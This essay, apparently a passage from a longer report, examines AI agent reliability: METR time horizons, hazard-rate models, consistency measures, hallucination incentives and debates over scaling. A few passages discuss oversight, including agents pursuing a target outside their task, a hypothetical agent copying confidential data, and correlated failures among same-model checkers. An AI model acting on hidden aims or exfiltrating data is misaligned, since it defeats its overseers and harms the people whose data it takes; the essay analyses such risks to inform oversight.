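steps. With 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps. With 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. The formula therefore also supports a more hopeful conclusion than LeCun's, because a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the achievable task ten times as long. A test of single steps would hardly register the improvement.

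LeCun's argument assumes that models never correct their mistakes, and the usual reply is that they can. An agent that edits a program can run the tests, see what its change broke, and fix it. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they matter, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes the growing length of tasks that agents can complete mainly to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. But self-correction helps only with errors that the agent can notice and undo. LeCun's arithmetic still applies to other errors, such as a wrong figure that nobody checks or a mistake in an email that has already been sent.

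### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested the other assumption with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

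The researchers then inserted false totals into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a network trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Larger models were just as susceptible. LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate was therefore too optimistic for these models.

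The accuracy of reasoning models, by contrast, stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong, perhaps because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right answer rather than a plausible continuation. Reasoning also let models do far more in one reply. The researchers looked for the largest number of words whose values a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model managed more than six, whatever its size. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 steps.

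A few lines of code would do this task perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success at it does not guarantee success on real tasks. The experiment is more useful for interpreting failures. A model can have the correct procedure and still fail because it makes a mistake while carrying it out, a point also at issue in the Tower of Hanoi dispute.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Most real jobs don't divide into equal steps. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times specialists as they attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed, or falls back on an expert's estimate when it has no reliable timing. An agent usually attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve to the agent's results,

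log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit that agent. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work and is little guide to how long an agent can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people METR timed had no previous knowledge of the projects, so a two-hour task might take a new employee two hours, while someone who already knew the code would often need less.

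Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation of how success declines with length. He suggested that each agent has a constant hazard rate, the same chance of failing in every minute of human time if it hasn't failed yet. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

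S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

where T50 is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

When Ord proposed this, the best agent in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first, 0.25, was close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data.

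### The trouble with Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits the model badly. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 289 minutes, so the model implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an actual 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which has the form

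S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here, s sets the time scale and k describes how the hazard changes during a task. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37, so people with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

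| Basis for Opus 4.5's 80% horizon | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 93 |
| Weibull curve with k = 0.6 | 44 |
| METR's own fitted curve | 27 |

Even a falling hazard rate doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's results. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for the model was no lower than for other agents.

Errors in the human times may explain part of the discrepancy. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) estimates that correcting for them would shorten the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and lengthen their 80% horizons by about 20%, though both corrections could be close to zero or much larger. If the central estimates applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 202 minutes and its 80% horizon about 32 minutes. A constant rate would then predict an 80% horizon of 65 minutes, which is closer than before but still about twice the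 corrected figure.

### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The discrepancy could also arise if some tasks are much harder for an agent than others that take people just as long. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on 70% of tasks and 20 minutes on the other 30%, with the same mixture at every length. Its average success rate is

S(t) = 0.7 × 0.5^(t/600) + 0.3 × 0.5^(t/20)

with t in minutes. That gives 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289, the same as Opus 4.5, although the hazard rate is constant within every task. The agent has already failed most of the hard tasks by the half-hour mark, and beyond that point its average falls slowly because the easy tasks are nearly all that it still completes. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

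*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's type of curve is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, some mixture of constant hazard rates produces exactly that curve, and so does some mixture of rising rates. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, so we can't tell from its curve whether the agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

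If the hazard rate is constant within each task, an agent completes a one-hour task four times in a row as often as it completes a four-hour task once. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 on average. The outcomes of repeated runs are therefore more consistent than a constant hazard rate would allow.

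In Zhao's model, this means the hazard rate rises within a task, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. The evidence is strongest for the five best models in METR's original data. It is weaker in the newer data, and disappears there when Zhao uses only tasks for which METR timed real people. Another possible explanation is that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. For example, an eight-hour task may contain a kind of problem that no one-hour task does. Zhao concludes that METR's data can't distinguish these explanations, and that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, so others need to check its results, although the simpler point about mixtures doesn't depend on them.

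Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found strong agreement between runs. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if all runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right probabilities. METR's tracker gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who has seen an agent complete a task can therefore be fairly confident that it will do so again, and trying again after a failure helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

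### How far the longest horizons can be trusted

Later models have much longer horizons. On METR's enlarged set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in January 2026. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more.

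Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then climbs steadily. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours. Their corrected horizons predicted unseen results better than METR's method did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

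Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. In a note on their limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

Time horizons are most uncertain at high success rates, which matter most to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. A constant hazard rate would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve gives about seven seconds. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull and METR's curve fitted the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differed by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

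### Twelve measures of reliability

A time horizon combines many kinds of failure into one number. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates them, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures have serious consequences. It defines twelve measures in four groups, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | What the measures cover |
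|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness (3) | how much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or the user rewords the instructions |
| Predictability (3) | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
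| Safety (2) | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, find the share of successful runs, p, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, the minimum. One that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64. One that always fails scores 1, because its outcome is predictable.

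The measure distinguishes agents that have the same accuracy. An agent that always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four has an accuracy of 60% and a consistency of 1. Another agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.04. A company could safely give the first agent the six tasks it always completes, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

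Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded each instruction five ways, and made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

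Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, which tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Most models handled failed tools and changed data formats well, but many did worse when the user reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

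### Does reliability really lag?

Low consistency can be a side effect of progress. If an agent's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 0.64 to 0, then returns to 0.64 if the success rate reaches 90%. A model that has just begun to solve harder tasks will therefore look erratic, and many of the GAIA tasks on which models improved may have been in this middle range. The overall score also has limited room to rise, because most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures.

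Using only five runs also raises the scores. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because chance makes some sets of five lopsided. This bias therefore doesn't explain why consistency was low.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention because no current model is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and people keep giving agents harder ones. They accept the objection that a model that is always right is automatically consistent. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since someone who asks for ideas usually wants different ones each time.

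The study's stated limitations include its use of only two benchmarks, one harness for each, and a language model to judge safety violations. The choice of harness could matter a lot, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra. It is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates, but weaker evidence that reliability will keep lagging behind accuracy.

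### Confidence and confident falsehoods

An agent that fails on one task in ten is much more useful if it can flag its failures. This takes both calibration and discrimination. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it assigns higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that assigns 70% confidence to every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help users decide which answers to check.

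In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination mostly improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why models state falsehoods so confidently. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has hardly seen them in training can only guess. Later training and testing reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns zero. A developer who picks the model with the highest score will therefore tend to pick one that always guesses.

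Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs m points, a model that is right with probability c earns on average

c − m × (1 − c)

by answering. This is above zero only if c is greater than m/(1 + m). A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

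This is a convincing account of why models guess when they could abstain. It doesn't explain every falsehood, because a model may assign a high probability to a false answer. The remedy also depends on the model's ability to distinguish its likely successes from its likely failures, which hasn't improved consistently. If a model does this poorly, a high penalty for wrong answers would make it withhold many correct ones too. Nonetheless, changing how benchmarks are marked is easy, and models with similar overall scores, such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, already differ greatly in how often they hallucinate.

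In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply a similar principle to agents. They count it as a success if a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, although a benchmark that records only completed tasks would count this as a failure.

### Random and systematic failures

Suppose two agents are supposed to pay an invoice for $100. One pays $90 half the time and $110 the other half. The other always pays $110. Both miss by $10 every time, but the first makes random errors and the second makes a systematic one. Statisticians separate the two with the formula

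average squared error = bias² + variance

where bias is the difference between the average payment and the correct one, and variance measures how much the payments scatter around their average. Both agents have an average squared error of 100. For the first it consists entirely of variance, and for the second entirely of bias.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) uses this kind of decomposition to study how capable AI systems will fail. It defines incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

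The random share of error can rise without systematic error becoming rarer or less harmful, and without the model getting worse. On a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, an agent's squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the variance share is p. By this measure, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time is "more incoherent" than one that succeeds 10% of the time, even though its total error is far lower.

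METR's data suggest that many failures are systematic, meaning that an agent fails the same task every time. Consistent failure doesn't imply that the agent is pursuing a goal, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will fail wherever it needs that knowledge. The decomposition shows whether failures repeat, but investigators have to find out why. Purposeful failures do occur, even if they are a small share of the total. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's agents took many coordinated steps towards a target outside their task.

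Overseers need different methods for each kind of error. They can detect random errors by running a task several times and comparing the results. But a hundred runs of the agent that always pays $110 would all agree, so an overseer would have to check the invoice to find the mistake. Using another copy of the same model as the checker has a similar weakness. Suppose each of three checkers misses 10% of errors. Then 0.1% of errors get past all three if the checkers fail independently, but 10% do if they always fail together. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model did tend to fail together, so a developer can't just multiply their failure rates.

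### Safety scores that track capability

A model may score better on a safety test merely because it is more capable. To check for this, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined general benchmarks into one capability score for each of many models, then measured how closely the models' scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, so a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

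A property can be important even if it correlates with capability. For example, knowing the correct dose of a drug makes medical advice safer, and more capable models know more doses. But this improvement would probably have happened without safety research, so it doesn't show that the research is working or that the model will refrain from the harmful things it can now do.

Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability with a Brier score, which can rise with accuracy alone. They calculate it as 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where an outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that always states 60% confidence and succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.76, while one that always states 90% and succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.91. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither one's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures,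 so the second scores higher only because it is more accurate. The separate measures of calibration and discrimination are more informative than the overall score.

The safety results are similarly ambiguous. The most capable models broke the fewest rules on τ-bench, but the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A model could make fewer of these errors just by getting better at arithmetic and at reading the airline's policy. This objection applies less to outcome consistency, since larger models were often no better at it.

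### Steadier execution and the agent's aim

Consistent behaviour makes an agent easier to test. If an agent breaks a rule every time a certain situation arises, one test of that situation reveals the problem. If it breaks the rule once in a thousand runs, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Engineers can also reproduce a consistent agent's failures and check whether a fix worked.

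These advantages depend on the tests including the right situations. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level very consistently, but researchers didn't see that it had the wrong aim until they moved the coin. Rabanser and colleagues similarly warn that, even by their own measures, an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user didn't intend. Their safety measures record broken rules and the resulting damage, and their study deliberately excludes adversarial attacks and questions of values.

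Unreliability can protect people when an agent has a harmful aim. Suppose a plan to copy confidential data requires 50 steps without a mistake. An agent with 98% accuracy per step completes it 36% of the time, and its failed attempts may leave traces that alert someone. With 99.9% accuracy, it completes the plan 95% of the time. The same improvement would help an honest agent complete a 50-step backup, so we can't tell the two agents apart by how well they execute their tasks.

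Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring agents to be more reliable as they gain autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a good assistant if a person reviews its work but unacceptable if it acts alone. An organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real customers. They stress that meeting these minimums should be necessary for release but never sufficient, because developers could train for the scores without removing the causes of failure.

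Pan and colleagues add a control that doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to do. They advise giving an agent instructions as detailed as those for a junior employee, but only the access of an untrusted computer account. Separate software enforces these limits, which the agent can't waive. An agent that can read a customer database but lacks permission to delete from it can't delete records, by accident or on purpose, unless the software has a flaw the agent can exploit.

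## Does further scaling close the gaps?

An agent that rarely fails gives its developers few failures to learn from. If it goes wrong once in 1,000 runs, they need about 100,000 runs to collect 100 examples of the fault. A person might correct such a mistake after making it once or twice, but a neural network usually needs many more examples. Reliability therefore depends partly on data efficiency, and the other gaps are linked in similar ways. These links affect whether more data and computation will be enough, because progress on one gap could help close several others, or one persistent gap could limit progress on all of them.

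### How the gaps make each other worse

A learner that needs 100,000 attempts can practise only on tasks that thousands of copies can replay from the same starting point. Most jobs aren't like that, so developers rely on skills carrying over from code, mathematics and games. As a rough model, suppose a job takes N attempts to learn from nothing. Earlier training supplies a share t of what the job requires, and a better learning method makes each attempt worth e times as much. The job then takes

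N × (1 − t) / e

attempts. If N is 100,000 and earlier training supplies 99%, the job still takes 1,000 attempts. A lawyer who sees 50 cases of some kind each year would need 20 years to provide them. A 20-fold gain in data efficiency with no transfer would leave 5,000 attempts, or 100 years. Together, the two improvements bring the number down to 50 cases, which is one year's work.

Those 50 cases are of little use if training on them damages what the network has already learned. The risk is greater with rare cases because the network may need many passes over the same few examples, and each pass can move the weights further from values that suited its old tasks. Replaying old data limits the damage but takes more computation. Developers therefore have good reason to keep training on tasks that can be rerun, even though the model could learn more about the job from the rare cases.

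Cremer and Whittlestone mapped such dependencies in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020). They restated the limitations from Cremer's interviews as 34 capabilities, and drew an arrow wherever progress on one seemed likely to help with another. Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and then retrieve, reuse and revise it, was among the capabilities with the most outgoing arrows. An agent needs flexible memory for continual learning, because new data may require it to change something it learned earlier, and for learning from rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. The other capability with many outgoing arrows was forming abstract, symbol-like representations.

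The map is tentative, since its two authors drew it without a panel of experts. They expected symbol-like representations to underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning, but networks learned both through more text and reinforcement learning, without developers first adding a separate component for symbols. The networks may have formed such representations by themselves, but nobody had to solve that problem first, so other apparent prerequisites may also be avoidable.

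### Five problems or fewer?

Data efficiency and generalisation overlap heavily. Learning from a few examples means drawing conclusions from them about unseen cases, so a learner that generalised as well as a person would need less data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers poor generalisation the more basic problem. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, he compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and contrasted that student with one who practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career.

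Forgetting seems to be a separate problem. The two-weight network lost its old task because the new training did nothing to preserve it, and better generalisation might not have prevented that. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few moves, but playing the game doesn't change its weights. Even a perfect learner couldn't answer some causal questions, because the data don't contain the answer.

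The evidence fits two underlying problems better than it fits five separate ones or a single one. Current systems learn too little from each experience, and they can't reliably add what they learn to their weights without losing something they had already learned. These two problems worsen weak causal models, high computing costs and unreliability, but don't fully explain them. For example, benchmarks reward guessing, so models also guess when they should abstain, and a better learner might just learn to guess more skilfully.

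### The case for more training and longer inputs

Supporters of scaling argue that companies need models to match the results of human learning, not its mechanism. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects continued scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it", as Transformer reports. On this view, a long enough input can hold a whole project, and developers can train the most useful lessons into the model's next version. Better models can also help build the practice environments for their successors.

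Past progress supports this case, because several abilities that once seemed to need new ideas came from larger networks and more training. In-context learning, for example, appeared in large models that developers had trained only to predict text.

Scale does much less for data efficiency in pretraining. The Chinchilla formula, with its original constants, predicts that a network of 70 billion weights needs about 430 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.0, and that a network of unlimited size would need about 140 billion. Enlarging the 70-billion-weight network therefore cuts the data needed by a factor of three at most, while the gap in data efficiency between models and children is five to six orders of magnitude. Other researchers dispute the constants, and loss isn't the same as usefulness, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size. Supporters of scaling have to argue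 that this inefficiency doesn't matter once the model is trained.

In a survey of 475 respondents, mostly academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the survey in March 2025, in its presidential panel's report on the future of AI research.

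The survey is good evidence that many researchers were sceptical about scaling, but it gives little reason to expect any particular gap to persist. Someone who expected scaling to close four of the five gaps could still answer "very unlikely". Respondents might also have read "current AI approaches" differently, with some including reinforcement learning on long reasoning and others considering it a new approach. They chose to take part, so they may not represent the field, and they answered before most of the gains from reasoning models.

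### The case for new learning methods

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that more training data cannot prepare a fixed system for the real world, because the world keeps producing rare cases that were not in the data and keeps changing after training ends. Engineers now respond by collecting new data and retraining the system. Dupoux and colleagues propose a three-part system that would do this itself.

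System A learns by observation, as a network does in pretraining. It can find abstract patterns in huge amounts of data, but it can't choose what to look at and has difficulty telling correlation from causation. System B learns by trying actions and seeing which bring rewards. It can discover new solutions, but it needs very many attempts and a well-defined reward.

The two systems can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A robot learning to open jars could use System A to reduce its camera images to a few useful facts, such as the position of the lid, and to predict what a twist will do. System B could then try out plans in that predictive model instead of on thousands of real jars. It could also turn a jar around to give System A a view it couldn't get by watching. System A's prediction errors could be used to reward the robot for exploring whatever it predicts worst.

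System M controls when each of these happens. It monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and opens or closes connections between the other two systems and a memory of past events. It might have the robot watch a person after several failed attempts, or replay old experiences while the robot is idle. Engineers now make most of these choices when they design a training run.

Getting started is hard because each part needs the others to work already. Dupoux and colleagues propose to copy evolution. In an inner loop, an agent learns throughout a simulated lifetime under a fixed System M. An outer loop compares many lifetimes and keeps the designs whose agents learned best. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes millions of such lifetimes. If each took 10²⁴ FLOP, the rough estimate for a human brain's computation by age 30, a million would take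 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimate for training Grok 4. Simpler and shorter lives would take far less compute, but might prepare System M less well for learning in the real world.

Parts of this design already work. Game-playing programs combine a learned world model with planning, and some training programs replay surprising experiences more often. But nobody has built the whole system, which Dupoux and colleagues present as a blueprint. They make a good case that current training leaves the important decisions to people, but they haven't shown that a system could make those decisions better.

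Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed also want systems that never stop learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so any model of it is an approximation that needs constant updating, however large the network. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The company they founded, Oak Lab, aims to build a continually learning system with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

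Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments don't show this, because they tested whether networks could keep learning, not whether they remembered earlier tasks. Sutton and Javed may have better unpublished results, but they also have a company to promote.

The two proposals conflict over simulation. Dupoux and colleagues would develop System M in simulated worlds, while Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". If the big world hypothesis is right, a System M developed in a simulator may learn behaviour that works only there. Dupoux and colleagues could reply that System M only has to learn when to explore, watch or practise, and that such rules may transfer better than facts about a particular world. Nobody has tested this on a large scale. For language models, at least, synthetic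 text has helped when researchers mixed it with real text, so Sutton and Javed's objection is too sweeping.

### Changing work with the gaps still open

According to Transformer, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that language models could transform the world even if they stayed at about their present level and never gained continual learning. Companies can reorganise work around what the models do well, for example by putting the relevant documents in the input, using software to check the results, and giving unusual cases to people.

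How much time this saves depends on how long the results take to check. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes and an agent gets it right 80% of the time. If a person can check the result in 10 minutes and redo the failures by hand, the average task takes 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 minutes of human time, a saving of 63%. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 57 minutes, a saving of only 5%. An unreliable system can therefore save a lot of time in programming, where tests are quick to run, but little in work that is slow to check.

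AI as Normal Technology's *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* gives a reason to expect slower change in many fields. Engineering products keep meeting unusual cases that their designers didn't foresee, and often take five to ten years to go from successful prototype to mass market. Many machine-learning engineers learned by working on advertisements and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm. In medicine or driving, a single failure can be catastrophic, so most of the work remains after a system does well on a benchmark.

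Mowshowitz's argument needs no new learning method, and it holds whether or not scaling continues to close the gaps. It is the best supported of the three positions for work that people can check easily, but it doesn't establish that AI systems will learn a job as people do.

### How past lists have aged

The limitations raised in Cremer's interviews in 2019 and early 2020 are a test of whether such gaps last. By late 2026, AI systems had overcome some of them, partly overcome others and made little progress on the rest.

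| Limitation | State in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | overtaken | even small models trained on 100 million words come close to people |
| Mathematical reasoning | overtaken | a model reached gold-medal level on new olympiad problems in 2025 |
| Causal reasoning | partly met | the best models solve small, fully visible systems, but hidden causes remain largely untested |
| Generalisation across fields | partly met | reinforcement learning on mathematics improves some other skills, but unevenly |
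| Uncertainty estimation | partly met | stated confidence has become more accurate on average, but often doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones |
| Flexible memory | partly met | agents save and retrieve notes, but sometimes don't apply them |
| Efficient learning | still standing | pretraining uses vastly more language than a child hears |
| Continual learning | still standing | agents keep notes, but repeated changes to the weights can still damage old abilities |
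| Interpretability | still standing | nobody can read most of what a network has stored in its weights |

This sorting involves judgement. Flexible memory, for example, counts as overtaken only if outside notes qualify as memory. Conscious experience of the world can't be sorted because there is no agreed test for it. But the overtaken items are mostly skills that a test can score, while those still standing mostly concern how the network learns or whether people can understand it. That pattern supports scaling as a way to produce skills, and it is also the best evidence for critics of current learning methods.

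Other predictions show the same pattern. Keras' *The limitations of deep learning* claimed that a model could not learn to turn a product description into a working codebase, even from millions of descriptions paired with their source code. Coding agents now build software from written requests, so the practical conclusion that such programming was out of reach for deep learning was wrong. The agents haven't disproved the narrow claim about producing a whole codebase in one pass, because they write code, run it and correct the errors.

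Gary Marcus has a more mixed record. In Nautilus, he stood by an early list of what deep learning lacked, which included ways to represent causal relationships and draw logical inferences. Models have since improved greatly at both. He also described the most powerful systems of the time as combining deep learning with several other techniques. This still partly describes current agents, which depend on search tools, ordinary programs and automatic checkers, though the neural network now plays a larger part.

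### Was there really no progress?

Language models had already made progress on generalisation by November 2025, when some sceptics claimed that they had made none at all on generalisation, data efficiency, continual learning or reliability. Models had won olympiad medals on new problems and improved greatly on ARC-AGI-1. Later results on ARC-AGI-3 weakened the sceptics' claim further.

It was more accurate about data efficiency. Qwen3 was trained on about 18 times as many tokens as Llama 2 had been two years earlier, so developers were getting better models largely by using more text. Researchers had found ways for models to learn several times as much from a small collection of text, but these methods required a lot of computation.

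The claim was also roughly right about continual learning in released products, whose weights stayed fixed, although researchers had by then shown in the laboratory that on-policy training and sparse memory layers could reduce forgetting substantially. On reliability, agents could complete much longer tasks than before, but their consistency from one run to the next had improved much less. "No progress" was therefore a poor summary, but the sceptics had identified two gaps that are easy to miss when test scores improve.

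### A prediction for 2026

By contrast, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way", according to Transformer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed.

By late November 2026, the prediction had not come true in any strong sense. As far as is publicly known, frontier models still didn't update their weights as people used them. Agents with saved notes or a long history worked faster on related tasks, but often failed to apply or revise what they had learned. Laboratory methods such as self-distillation had reduced forgetting, but the experiments didn't cover months of varied work.

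Douglas didn't define "satisfying", but he was partly right by a weaker standard that counts better memory outside the network as success. He also predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expected, but robots still failed at most household tasks in 2026. Douglas was well informed but probably too optimistic about the date, though neither result shows that continual learning is impossible with current methods.

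### Steady trends or a sudden jump

If scaling is enough, forecasters can extend existing trends and expect moderate errors. Even the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 would have caused only a small error in a forecast of combined capability scores. Individual abilities would still surprise people, but they would have some warning from the overall pace of progress.

A new learning method could break those trends. Developers following the Chinchilla recommendation double their data about once a year, so a method that made each token of text as useful as ten are now would equal 3.3 years of data growth. Learning from use could bring a larger change. A million agents working eight hours a day gain as much experience daily as one person does in about 4,000 working years. If a network could combine what they learned without forgetting, its abilities might grow substantially between safety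 tests.

Cremer and Whittlestone warn in *Artificial Canaries* (2021) that achieving one key capability could lead to very rapid progress on those that depend on it. That would leave little time between the first warning and the consequences. However, a new method might need years of engineering before its largest gains appear, as the Transformer did. A small experiment could also understate the method's value if its benefit grew with scale. Forecasters should therefore look at how a method's advantage changes with network size and the number of updates, as well as its size in the first experiment.

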